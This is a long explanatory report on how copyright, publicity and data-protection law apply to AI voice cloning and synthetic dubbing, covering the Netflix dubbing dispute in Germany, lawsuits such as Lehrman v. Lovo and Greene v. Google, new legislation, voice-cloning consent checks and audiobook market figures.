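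The BFFS then asked Artur-Axel Wandtke, an emeritus professor of copyright law at Humboldt University in Berlin, to review the firm's work. Wandtke (2026), in *Gutachterliche Überprüfung des „Rechtsgutachtens Netflix AI Training“ der Kanzlei Spirit Legal*, rejects most of it. He argues that unclear wording doesn't invalidate a licence under German copyright law, because courts interpret the wording and, in case of doubt, leave the rights with the performer. He cites a case about dubbing contracts, brought by the BFFS's predecessor, in which the Federal Court of Justice refused to strike down grants of rights for going beyond the contract's purpose. He adds that Netflix had stopped using the arbitration clause by January 21.

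Wandtke, the union's expert, seems to have the stronger copyright argument, but his reasoning should not reassure actors much. He reads the clause as expressly permitting AI training, but only to develop and improve Netflix's own systems. He and the boycotters therefore agree about what the clause allows, which makes it harder to call the boycotters' concern a misunderstanding.

The two sides also partly agree on data protection. Wandtke accepts that a voice can be biometric data and that AI training may involve processing it as such. But he argues that the strict ban on processing such data applies only when the purpose is to identify someone, whereas a dubbing replica is meant to play a role.

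He thinks the contract helps actors with enforcement. An actor who suspects that an unrecognisable voice came from their recordings can allege a breach, and a court may then require Netflix to explain how it made the voice. Without the contract, the actor would have no claim. This is a real advantage, but the actor still has to notice something suspicious in a voice that may sound nothing like their own.

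Each opinion was paid for by one side, and Wandtke's is a review of Spirit Legal's arguments rather than a full assessment of the contract. No German court had ruled on an AI clause in a dubbing contract when Spirit Legal wrote its opinion.

### Complaints, a lawsuit and a pay rise

In September 2026 the VDS asked the Federal Cartel Office to examine whether Netflix was abusing its market position, and several speakers complained to Berlin's data protection authority (Hesse 2026, *Netflix unter Druck*). The competition complaint will depend partly on whether dubbing actors have realistic alternatives to Netflix. Wandtke criticises Spirit Legal for never defining the market, which any competition case would have to do first.

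Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa, announced in November that he would sue Netflix. He had asked the company what data it held about him, and its answer allegedly showed that it had already trained AI systems on his recordings without his knowledge and without paying him. Netflix told the news agency dpa that its use of AI complied with the law and pointed to its agreement with the BFFS, according to medianet's *Deutsche Stimme von Jason Momoa will wegen KI-Training Netflix klagen* (2026). If the training happened before Klemm was offered the new clause, Netflix will need another legal basis, such as an older contract or the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining. Klemm planned to file by the end of the year with support from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, according to 林's *Netflix調高德語配音分潤 未設防AI訓練再掀產業爭議* (2026).

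Netflix and the BFFS agreed on better pay from January 1, 2027. The annual bonus pool for successful productions will rise from €475,000 to €750,000, with 82.5 percent going to series, and Netflix will pay pension contributions for dubbing it commissions. *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* (Schock, 2026) cites trade press figures that put the bonus for the most successful series at about €71,000, shared among everyone who dubbed it. If 40 actors shared it equally, each would get about €1,775.

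Only the year's 15 most successful series and 15 most successful films qualify for the bonus, so it is not a payment for training. An actor whose recordings improve Netflix's software gets nothing from the pool if the programme isn't one of those 30. The new deal does not change the training clause.

Netflix has kept working without some of the boycotting voice actors by replacing the regular German voices in *Lupin* and *Diplomatische Beziehungen* (*The Diplomat*), according to *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026). The boycott has also hurt Netflix, since several other originals have come out without German audio. As of late November, neither side had given way on the clause.

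The actors have more bargaining power than most because viewers notice when a familiar voice changes. They also had some legal protection before the dispute began. In August 2025, a Berlin court ruled against a YouTuber who used AI to imitate the German voice of Bruce Willis. But critics cited by Galaxus, an online shop that also publishes a magazine, warn that blanket consent can undermine this protection.

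### "Deadly Patient"

In July 2026, Amazon's Prime Video withdrew the thriller *Deadly Patient* after people mocked its German dub online. The dub translated "I should have died there" as the ungrammatical "Ich sollte da gestorben haben". *KI-Einsatz im Streaming* (Leclere, 2026) describes another scene in which a couple kiss and exchange endearments before one tells the other "Geh weg" ("Go away").

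RTL's *„Ich sollte da gestorben haben* (2026) reports that viewers and dubbing professionals suspected AI had been used to dub a film on Amazon Prime Video because the dialogue was wooden and robotic. Amazon removed the film for the time being as criticism grew, according to WinFuture's *Amazon Prime Video stoppt peinlich-lustige KI-Synchronisation* (2026). *Mit KI synchronisiert* (2026) reports that Amazon denied responsibility for the dub, so an outside supplier presumably delivered it. Leclere reports that Amazon also removed other films.

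Poor quality and public mockery, not a rule, seem to have caused the withdrawal. The EU's disclosure duties for deepfakes didn't apply until August 2, and they would have required at most a notice, not the dub's removal. The Netflix agreement wouldn't have applied either, since it covers only dubbing made for Netflix.

The case is a poor precedent for dubbing actors because much of what people laughed at was bad translation, which a competent editor could have fixed quickly. A fluent synthetic dub might have attracted no attention, even though it would have displaced the same actors if anyone had planned to hire them.

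In late 2025, Amazon withdrew English AI dubs of anime, including the series *Banana Fish*, after viewers mocked their flat delivery. Such backlash can push companies to drop bad AI dubs, but it protects actors only until the software improves.

### Films that nobody would have dubbed

Producers and streaming services argue that AI dubbing mostly creates dubs that would not otherwise exist. Amazon's first trial, announced in March 2025, covered 12 licensed films and series that the company said would not otherwise have been dubbed, with language professionals checking the results. Audible has made a similar argument about books without an audio edition.

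There is some evidence that viewers want dubbing. YouTube, which offers automatic dubbing, said in September 2025 that creators who added soundtracks in other languages got more than a quarter of their viewing time from audiences outside the video's main language. Those soundtracks included human dubs, so the figure doesn't show that viewers want synthetic voices. It is also weak evidence about feature films, where viewers expect acting.

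The argument for AI dubbing is most convincing for small films and languages with few speakers, because the audience may be too small to cover the cost of a cast and studio. AI dubbing also helps viewers who can't read subtitles, including young children and people with poor sight. Wolters Kluwer's *From Hollywood to Germany* mentions that AI may also allow a production to finish without recasting a part when a performer falls ill.

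But services don't use AI dubbing only for titles that lack a human dub. Amazon's English AI dubs of anime films included one for *No Game, No Life Zero*, which already had a professional English version. The argument also doesn't work for popular Netflix originals in German. The dubbing actor Ranja Bonalana told c't, heise online's sister magazine, that Netflix had hoped to enter the German market without dubbing and that this failed spectacularly. German audiences evidently want dubbing enough for Netflix to pay for it.

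A title can lack a dubbed soundtrack for reasons other than expense. Some Netflix originals, for example, now have no German audio because of the dispute over the training clause. If Netflix dubbed them with AI, they would count as newly accessible, but the software would be replacing actors who were willing to work on different terms. A better test of whether AI is replacing actors would be to check if a service's spending on human dubbing holds steady as its AI catalogue grows. Amazon and Netflix haven't published the figures needed to check this.

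### Italy, Japan and Britain

In Italy, Law 132 of 2025, in force since October that year, makes it a crime to cause a person unjust harm by distributing AI-falsified images, video or voices without that person's consent, if the fakes could pass as genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison, and prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim. An Italian dubbing actor could use this law against someone who cloned their voice. It wouldn't help the actor if a distributor used a stock voice, or used AI to make an American star's voice speak Italian with the star's permission.

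In November 2024, three Japanese organisations representing voice actors and their agencies issued a joint statement asking companies to get permission before using a person's voice with generative AI, to label the result, and not to use AI voices in animation or in dubbing foreign films. The last demand would protect local actors from being replaced by any AI voice, not just a copy of their own. But it is a request by one side of the industry, and studios can ignore it without breaching a contract.

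British actors are more often the ones being dubbed, because studios sell their English-language performances abroad. In December 2025 their union, Equity, asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure adequate AI protections. Turnout was 75 percent, and more than 99 percent of voters said yes. Equity held the vote to strengthen its position in negotiations with Pact, the producers' association. The vote was indicative, so Equity would need a formal ballot before it could lawfully call on members to refuse.

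A British actor's right to refuse AI dubbing could incidentally protect a dubbing actor in Rome, since a studio that couldn't use the British actor's voice in Italian might hire an Italian actor instead. However, the Italian actor would have no say if the British actor accepted a fee, and the studio could still use a stock synthetic voice if the British actor refused.

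## What can performers do when a voice is copied without permission?

A union contract helps a performer whose employer has signed it. A performer who hears their voice in a stranger's product has to go to court or file a complaint with a platform. Their chances of success depend largely on whether the stranger copied a recording, the words of a book or only the sound of the voice.

### Copyright covers the recording

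In the United States, the copyright owner of a sound recording can stop others from duplicating its actual sounds, but Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the original, however closely. Congress wrote that rule long before voice cloning, but it fits voice replicas well because the software produces speech the performer never recorded.

If someone uploads a narrator's recording of a novel to a video site without permission, the upload infringes copyright. If the same person clones her voice to narrate a different book, the new audiobook contains none of the recorded sounds, so it may not infringe the copyright in her recording. Her publisher probably owns that copyright, so she may not be able to sue even over the upload.

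### Bette Midler and the Ford commercial

The right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their identity, fills part of this gap. In the leading American case on voices, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want To Dance" for a 1985 television advertisement, but her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been Midler's backing singer for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Many of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler, and a number of people told Midler that the advertisement sounded exactly like her record.

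The agency had a licence for the song and didn't use Midler's name or picture. California's publicity statute didn't help her, because it covered the use of a person's actual voice and the agency had used Hedwig's. But the appeals court found a remedy in California's common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Judge Noonan (1988), in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, wrote that a voice "is as distinctive and personal as a face". He also asked why the agency had gone to such trouble to imitate Midler if her voice had no value. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

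The ruling in Midler v. Ford covers only the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Few audiobook narrators are widely known in that sense, and using a cloned voice to read a novel isn't obviously using it to sell anything except the novel.

Copyright law can defeat a performer's claim. *In the Courts* (2007), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, discusses Midler's case alongside the later *Laws v. Sony* (2006). Debra Laws objected when Sony used a sample of her singing in a Jennifer Lopez song. Sony had licensed the recording from its copyright owner, and the court held that federal copyright law displaced her publicity claim. A company that licenses a singer's real recording from a record label may therefore owe her nothing, even though it may owe her money for imitating her voice.

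### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two New York voice actors, sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. An anonymous buyer paid Lehrman $1,200 and promised to use his recordings only for research. Another paid Sage $400 for what he called test scripts for radio advertisements and said they would stay inside the company. According to their lawsuit, both buyers worked for Lovo, a California company that sells synthetic voices, and one was its co-founder.

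In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast narrated partly in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They found that Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". Lovo replied that it had permission and that sales were negligible.

In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, letting some claims continue and rejecting the rest. At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts alleged by the plaintiffs are true and decides only whether the law would give them a remedy.

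| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | The ban on using a person's "voice" without written consent includes replicas |
| New York consumer law | Survived | Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it didn't have |
| Copyright: Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo played part of it to investors |
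| Copyright: AI training | Failed, but the actors could try again | The complaint never explained how training works |
| Copyright: speech from the replicas | Failed | Imitating a voice doesn't duplicate a recording |
| Trademark | Failed | The actors sell their voices as a service, not as a brand |
| Federal false advertising | Failed | Lovo openly sold the voices as clones |
| Fraud | Failed | The actors showed no out-of-pocket loss, and the claim repeated the contract claim |
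| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Failed | The Civil Rights Law replaces these claims |

The Civil Rights Law claim matters most for other performers, because it doesn't require fame or a contract. Lovo argued that the legislature had excluded living people from protection when it passed a separate rule on digital replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed, because New York's courts had already applied the older law to computer-generated images of living people. He also ruled that Lovo couldn't avoid the claim by giving the voices invented names, because he thought allowing this would open a "massive" loophole.

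The law gives performers only one year from first publication to sue, and Lovo had begun using the voices well over a year before the suit. Oetken accepted that each new recording might start a new one-year period, because a replica keeps producing new speech, unlike an old photograph that is reprinted. Otherwise, a company could keep its use of a replica quiet for a year and then use it freely.

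The consumer claim should concern publishers because Lovo told subscribers they could use its voices commercially, including in audiobooks. Oetken pointed out that subscribers could be liable under the Civil Rights Law, since they too lacked the actors' written consent. A publisher that buys a stock synthetic voice may therefore be using a replica of someone's voice without knowing it. It should ask the voice company where the voice came from and who will pay if the answer is wrong.

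The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the training claim. The company then filed for bankruptcy, which automatically halted the lawsuit, according to *lerhman v lovo*, a running record of the case on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The most useful American ruling on voice replicas has therefore led to no trial or damages. If the actors win, they may have to share Lovo's remaining assets with its other creditors.

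### The narrators' suits

In August 2024, audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, together with authors and a publisher, brought a similar case against ElevenLabs. They alleged that the company had used audiobook recordings to build two of its ready-made voices, "Bella" and "Adam". The narrators relied on state laws about the use of a person's identity. The plaintiffs also argued that ElevenLabs must have bypassed the audiobooks' copy protection, which federal law prohibits.

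The two sides settled without publishing the terms. The settlement may have been good for the narrators, but nobody else can learn from it what a copied voice is worth, and no judge decided whether "Bella" was really Vacker's voice.

Other narrators have sued Google and Meta, claiming that the companies used their voices to develop AI. In the summer of 2026, both companies asked federal judges to dismiss the suits (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). Claims about training are harder to bring under publicity law than the Lovo claim was, because a general model may never produce a voice recognisable as the narrator's.

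### When a voice only sounds similar

David Greene, a former host of the American radio programme *Morning Edition*, says that Google's NotebookLM uses his voice. NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts. Greene had no business relationship with the product and learned of the resemblance from journalists and users, according to the *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026).

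David Greene sued Google in California in January 2026, alleging that NotebookLM cloned his voice. His complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), relies on the state's publicity statute and common law, unfair competition, and unjust enrichment. Google says NotebookLM's male voice is based on a paid professional actor. Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* reports that a forensic analysis cited in the lawsuit found, with 53 to 60 percent confidence, that Google trained the voice on Greene's recordings. That is weak evidence by itself, only slightly better than chance if the percentage is a probability, as it appears to be.

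Google moved the case to federal court and argued that it was really about copyright, because Greene was complaining that someone had copied his broadcasts, as Vondran Legal's *Can an AI Company Imitate a Famous Voice Without Permission?* explains. If the court had accepted that argument, Greene might have lost as Debra Laws did. Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back to state court in July, holding that it concerned the voice NotebookLM produced rather than the recordings that went into it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google suffers another legal setback* (2026).

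In October a California judge also rejected Google's argument that Greene had no valid claim even if the facts he alleged were true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Neither judge has decided whether Google copied his voice.

If Google is telling the truth, Greene's case raises the hard question of whether the actor, who presumably agreed to let Google use his voice, should lose the work because a more famous person sounds like him. Oetken raised a similar problem when he rejected the trademark claim against Lovo. Trademark law doesn't require the defendant to know about or intend the copying, so allowing the claim would have let Lehrman sue a new voice actor who merely happened to sound like him.

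The Midler ruling avoids this by requiring deliberate imitation. A performer then needs evidence of how the company made the voice, such as the casting notice, the instructions to the actor, the training recordings or the prompts. Midler had this evidence because the agency had tried to hire her first. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to voice the product, complained that it sounded like her. The company said it had hired a different actress before approaching Johansson. No court ruled on the dispute, but OpenAI's request to Johansson made it harder to believe that the resemblance was a coincidence.

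Most performers never receive such an offer. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,067 reports of voice-related incidents from Americans, including voice actors. They describe lesser-known performers as easier targets than Johansson, who can draw on lawyers and cooperative platforms. A narrator is also less likely than a film star to learn that a replica of their voice exists.

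A right against imitation can also become too broad. Four years after Midler's victory, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that musicians were extending the idea to instruments. Carlos Santana had sued a brewer over an advertisement that imitated his guitar playing and settled out of court, and Chris Isaak's lawyers wanted a carmaker to withdraw another advertisement. If one person can own a guitar style, one person might also own a warm, unhurried way of reading crime novels, and new narrators would have to avoid the styles they admire.

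A class action against Suno, an AI music company, will test the line between an artist's style and identity. The musicians say users can type in an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist. Suno answers that the prompt is the user's act, that its software replaces names with genre descriptions, and that nobody owns a style. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that because the musicians had just filed a new complaint, the judge denied Suno's request to dismiss the case on November 25. Suno can make the same arguments again.

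A typed name is good evidence of intent, as was the agency's call to Midler's manager. A sensible rule would let a company use any voice it obtained honestly, even one that resembles a star's, but would not let it set out to copy a particular person and then claim the resemblance is a coincidence. Once a performer has shown a strong resemblance, the company should have to explain where the voice came from, because it holds most of the evidence.

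### Rulings in China, Germany, India and Japan

Courts elsewhere have protected voices under very different laws.

| Court | What happened | Legal basis | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Internet Court, April 2024 | A company used a narrator's audiobook recordings to build a voice product | The Civil Code's protection of a person's voice | 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) and an apology |
| Berlin regional court, August 2025 | A YouTuber used an imitation of the German voice of Bruce Willis in two videos | The general right of personality, with payment for unjust enrichment | €4,000 plus legal costs |
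| Bombay High Court, July 2024 | Websites offered AI versions of the singer Arijit Singh's voice | Personality rights | No money at this stage, but a temporary ban |
| Tokyo District Court, September 2026 | A TikTok account posted more than 180 videos with a clone of an anime actor's voice | A right of publicity developed by judges | None, because he lost |

The Beijing case is the closest to an audiobook narrator's usual position. A media company hired the narrator, owned the copyright in her recordings, and passed them to a software company, which turned her voice into a text-to-speech product. The court held that owning the recordings did not entitle the media company to license her voice for AI, and it made both companies pay. American narrators wanted this protection when they found the Findaway clause, which let someone else permit Apple to train on their work.

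The Chinese court ordered no damages from businesses that had resold or used the product without being at fault. In New York, Lovo's subscribers could be liable under Oetken's reasoning even if they were innocent. The Chinese approach is fairer to a small publisher that has bought a voice in good faith, but it leaves the performer with fewer people to sue if the voice company goes bankrupt.

In Berlin, the actor Manfred Lehmann recovered €2,000 per video, the amount a licence would have cost, from a YouTuber who had copied his voice. The YouTuber was promoting a shop, and the court did not accept satire as an excuse. It was enough that many listeners would think the voice was Lehmann's. The way the award was calculated is less encouraging for performers, because copying without permission is cheaper than buying a licence if copiers who are caught pay only the normal fee plus legal costs and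 most are never caught.

The Indian order covered the tools as well as individual recordings. It stopped the named companies from offering Singh's voice while the case continued, which is more useful to a singer than a small payment years later. A celebrity can get such an order quickly, but an unknown narrator may find it harder to show that their identity has commercial value.

The Japanese actor Kenjiro Tsuda lost his case because the account and its videos had already disappeared, leaving nothing to remove. The court still held, for the first time in Japan, that a person's voice can have publicity rights, which the Supreme Court had recognised for names and portraits in 2012. Japan's economy ministry is considering whether to mention voices explicitly in the unfair competition law.

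### The ScotRail announcer

In May 2025 the Scottish voice-over artist Gayanne Potter complained that "Iona", the synthetic announcer on ScotRail's trains, was a version of her voice. She had made recordings in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, a text-to-speech company, and said she had thought they were for uses such as accessibility and e-learning. ReadSpeaker said its contract with her allowed the use.

ScotRail at first kept the voice but agreed that summer to replace it. Potter had the support of the actors' union Equity and a lot of press coverage. It also helped that the Scottish government owns the railway, so passengers could complain to politicians. A performer who finds her voice in a foreign company's telephone menu may have none of these advantages.

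In its response, ReadSpeaker relied on what Potter had signed, and many of these disputes end up depending on the performer's contract. Publicity laws usually protect people only from use without consent, so a vague old contract can defeat a strong claim unless a statute voids it.

### Tennessee, Denmark and the NO FAKES Act

Three pieces of legislation deal directly with copied voices. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) took effect on July 1, 2024. It covers both real and simulated voices if people can readily identify the person, so Midler would not have needed to rely on common law there.

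The Act also covers the makers of software whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice without authorisation. A website devoted to celebrity clones would probably be covered, but a general cloning service could argue that most of its customers copy their own voices. Record companies may sue on behalf of artists who have exclusive contracts with them. This helps musicians who can't afford a lawyer but doesn't give narrators comparable help.

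In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a similar right to copyright law. Its draft would let anyone object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their voice, face or other personal features, and it has a separate rule for artists' performances. The government planned for the law to take effect on March 31, 2026. The terms described here come from the 2025 draft, and later versions may have changed them.

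In the United States, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, 2026. The bill would give every individual a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones, as Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight explains. The right would count as intellectual property, which is an exception to the federal law that shields websites from lawsuits over their users' posts.

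| | ELVIS Act | Danish draft | NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Unauthorised commercial users, people who knowingly publish a replica, and makers of tools mainly for unauthorised copying | Anyone who publishes a realistic imitation without consent | Anyone who produces or distributes an unauthorised replica |
| Takedown | Through a court order | By notice to the platform | By notice to the platform, with a right to contest it |
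| Exceptions | Include news, criticism, satire and parody | Include satire, parody and social criticism, but not some dangerous misinformation | Include news and parody |
| After death | At least 10 years | 50 years | Up to 70 years |

Particle.news' *Senate Judiciary Panel Clears No Fakes Act* (2026) describes the bill's takedown procedure and its protection after death. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* adds that penalties could reach $750,000 and that replica licences could last at most ten years. The bill would give American performers a time limit that most of SAG-AFTRA's agreements lack.

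The committee vote sent the bill to the full Senate. The House of Representatives would also have to pass it, and as of June its judiciary committee had not considered the companion bill, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). For now, an American performer's rights vary by state.

### The free speech objections

A law against copying voices could easily apply to impressionists, documentary makers and people who mock politicians. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, and the American Civil Liberties Union have opposed the NO FAKES bill. Three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, voiced First Amendment concerns even as the committee approved it, and the Democrat Alex Padilla brought up the obligations it would place on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026).

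The critics worry mainly about the takedown system, which NetChoice says creates a "dangerous financial incentive". A platform loses only a video if it removes a lawful parody, but it could face a large penalty if it wrongly leaves a replica online. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to pay $750,000 has an expected cost of $750, which is more than most videos earn. Platforms would therefore have reason to remove nearly everything that anyone complains about, including satire that its target simply dislikes.

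The sponsors reply that the bill targets theft, not speech. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) argues that AI shouldn't give scammers "a free pass", and Congresswoman María Elvira Salazar's *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances* (2026) says the House version preserves free speech. The exceptions for news and parody address part of the criticism, and the revised bill lets people contest a removal.

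These safeguards would work better in court than on a platform. A judge can listen to a sketch and decide whether it is parody, but a platform handling thousands of notices may not try. It may also take so long to restore a joke it removed about an election that the election is already over.

The objection is much weaker for audiobooks and advertisements. Someone who sells a thriller in a narrator's cloned voice is not commenting on the narrator, and can publish the same words in another voice. A narrower bill could require quick removal of replicas that people sell or use in advertising, and leave disputed political and artistic uses to the courts. That would protect most working performers with less harm to free speech, although it would do less for people imitated out of malice.

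### Checking consent before making a clone

Preventing unauthorised copying would be better than suing over it afterwards. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tried to clone voices from publicly available audio using six companies' services. Four of the companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed. They only required the tester to tick a box or make a similar declaration.

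The other two did more. Descript asked for a recorded statement of consent, and Resemble AI asked the user to record the voice live. The testers got around Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer into the microphone.

A stronger check would be to have the user read a random sentence aloud within a few seconds and compare that voice with the uploaded recording. A thief with only an old audiobook would not have a recording of that sentence. But the thief could generate one with a different cloning tool, so even this check becomes weaker as clones improve. Checking the user's identity as well would at least identify someone the performer could sue.

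Such checks matter most for casual copying. They would not have helped Lehrman and Sage, who willingly recorded their voices without knowing the client was Lovo. Lovo itself then allegedly broke its promise to them. To prevent that, a voice company would have to keep a signed consent for every voice it sells and let an outsider inspect the records.

### Pirated and re-voiced audiobooks on YouTube

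Pirates can upload a stolen audiobook to YouTube unchanged, or upload a synthetic voice reading the same text. YouTube's Content ID system compares new uploads with reference recordings from copyright owners, who can block a match or take its advertising revenue. The system works well on direct copies but may find no match for a re-voiced book, because the audio is different.

The re-voiced version still infringes copyright because it copies the author's words. The author or publisher can send YouTube a takedown notice under American copyright law. If the uploader contests the notice, YouTube normally restores the video after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. An uploader who receives three valid complaints within 90 days can lose the channel, but can easily open another.

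| What the pirate uploads | What it copies | Who can normally demand removal |
|---|---|---|
| The original audiobook | Recording and text | Publisher or author |
| The same book in a stock voice | Text | Author or publisher |
| The same book in the narrator's cloned voice | Text and voice | Author or publisher; the narrator can make a privacy complaint |
| An out-of-copyright book in the narrator's cloned voice | Voice | Only the narrator, through a privacy complaint |

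Since 2024, YouTube has let people request the removal of AI content that imitates their voice or face. It treats these requests as privacy complaints and doesn't promise to grant every one. It considers, among other things, whether the person is identifiable and whether the video is parody.

A narrator is in the weakest position when someone clones their voice to read a public-domain book such as *Pride and Prejudice*. Anyone may use Austen's text, and the new audio doesn't duplicate the narrator's recording, so a copyright takedown notice would fail. The narrator can ask YouTube to act under its own policy or sue the uploader, who may be anonymous. The NO FAKES bill would let the narrator send a legal notice that YouTube could be liable for ignoring, but the narrator would still have to find the video first.

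## Are synthetic voices taking work from human narrators and actors?

Synthetic voices are probably already taking short, low-paid jobs in advertising and corporate narration. It is harder to tell whether audiobook narrators have lost much work, because the industry publishes figures on titles and sales but very few on how many narrators it hires or what they earn.

### Many titles, little revenue

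By May 2024, Audible had accumulated 40,000 Virtual Voice books in about six months. TechSpot's *40,000 AI-narrated audiobooks flood Audible, dividing authors and listeners* credits the count to Bloomberg. VoxBooster (2026), a website that collects audiobook statistics, puts the total at 50,000 to 60,000 or more by mid-2025. The site is a weak source, but if its figures are right, growth slowed from nearly 7,000 books a month to fewer than 2,000. The current total is unclear. Authors also have more tools to choose from. Spotify announced one for AI-narrated audiobooks in May 2026, according to Hershberger's *Spotify's Audiobooks Add-On Is Driving Real Sales* (2026).

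The annual sales survey by the APA, the audiobook trade body, shows a much larger increase in audiobooks of all kinds. The 2025 figures below come from Price, the 2024 title count from PPC Land (2026) and the 2024 revenue from Publishers Weekly (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active titles | 525,000 | 750,000 | Up 43% |
| Sales revenue | $2.22 billion | $2.43 billion | Up 9% |
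| Average revenue per title | About $4,230 | $3,240 | Down 23% |

AI narration earned 0.03 percent of the 2025 revenue, or about $730,000. In *News Summary*, Dan Holloway, who edits news for an association of self-published authors, suspects that AI tools explain much of the growth in titles and finds the revenue figure "hard to believe". He also notes that revenue per title is falling. Adding 225,000 titles that sold nothing would have cut the average by 30 percent on its own, so the fall doesn't mean that older audiobooks earned less.

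If the $730,000 covered all of Audible's Virtual Voice books, the average book would have earned less than $15 in a year. These books probably sell very little, and the survey probably leaves many of them out. The total comes only from APA members who supply data, and the survey of 2023 sales drew on 27 publishers, according to Publishers Weekly (2024). Authors who self-publish a single book through Amazon are not among them. Audible takes part, but it is unclear whether the revenue it reports includes sales of self-published Virtual Voice books.

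A sales survey can also miss listening that brings in little or no money. A subscriber may try an AI-narrated book without paying extra, and 45 percent of audiobook listeners have used YouTube, where many uploads are pirated. Such listening may help explain why 16 percent of listeners have heard an AI-voiced audiobook even though these books account for so little revenue.

Audible reports more than 50 million minutes of listening to AI audio, a figure the publishing journalist Jane Friedman cites alongside the APA's. That is about 830,000 hours, or 83,000 complete plays of a ten-hour book. Spread over 50,000 titles, it comes to only about 17 hours per title.

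The two figures may be compatible. If those hours earned $730,000, a ten-hour book brought in just under $9 each time someone finished it, which is a believable price for a cheap audiobook. However, Friedman doesn't say what period the minutes cover, and Audible sells in many countries while the APA covers only the United States.

Storytel's experience also suggests that demand for stock voices is small. Its chief executive, Helena Gustafsson, told Publishers Weekly that listeners choose a human narrator when they can, but that cloned voices of popular narrators get significant use. Unknown narrators may therefore face more serious competition from replicas of famous narrators, which can read any number of books, than from stock voices.

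### What publishers do with AI

Publishers and studios use AI for more than narration. For a white paper that the Frankfurt book fair published on September 4 (Frankfurter Buchmesse, 2026), Javier Celaya's company Dosdoce.com interviewed audio professionals around the world. In *Who is Narrating the Future?*, Cox (2026) reports that 85 percent of the 85 respondents used AI somewhere in production, but only 17 percent, or about 14 respondents, used it in more than six phases. The first figure is weak evidence about narrators' jobs, because a studio that uses AI only to find misread words may count the same as one that uses it to read the whole book.

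Respondents said they used AI alongside people, not to replace them. Half of the respondents worked for production studios, 36 percent for publishers, and the rest for streaming platforms or distributors. Narrators weren't listed as a group, so these answers come from the companies that hire them.

Respondents reported cost savings of 20 to 50 percent in their second and third years of using AI, well below the 85 to 95 percent that vendors may advertise. A ten-hour novel that costs $4,000 to record and edit would cost $2,000 to $3,200 at the reported savings and $200 to $600 at the advertised ones. A studio could save 20 percent, or $800, through faster editing alone and still pay the narrator the full $2,000.

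The white paper suggests that savings are lower because many companies use AI in only one or two stages. Bookwire, a digital book distributor, says that editing a long synthetic recording, particularly in fiction, takes so much time that it often cancels out much of the cost advantage. For that reason, Bookwire doesn't expect software to replace human narrators soon.

This argument is convincing for publishers with high standards. But a self-published author may accept the software's first version, errors included, and then the narration costs nothing. Inexperienced narrators depend most on authors with small budgets, so the time needed for editing gives them little protection.

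Restrictions set by literary agents, publishers and authors made up half of the barriers to wider AI use in the white paper. Some wanted to protect human narrators, while others doubted the quality or expected listeners to dislike it. Companies that used no AI, 15 percent of respondents, gave similar reasons, including that clients had forbidden it.

### Expansion or replacement?

The large number of unrecorded books supports the companies' argument that AI narration mostly fills gaps. Rijo cites Spotify's estimate of about one million audiobooks against more than 40 million ebooks. Bob Carrigan of Audible counts fewer than two million audiobooks against 100 to 150 million printed books and ebooks, according to Audible. By either estimate, fewer than 3 percent of books have an audio edition. TechSpot reported in 2024 that 96 percent of self-published Kindle books had no audio edition in 2023.

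The gap is wider in languages other than English. Audible (2025) reports that more than 85 percent of listening on its service is in the customer's local language, although most audiobooks are in English. A history of fishing written in Norwegian, for example, may never sell enough copies to cover a narrator's fee, in which case AI narration doesn't take work from a human narrator.

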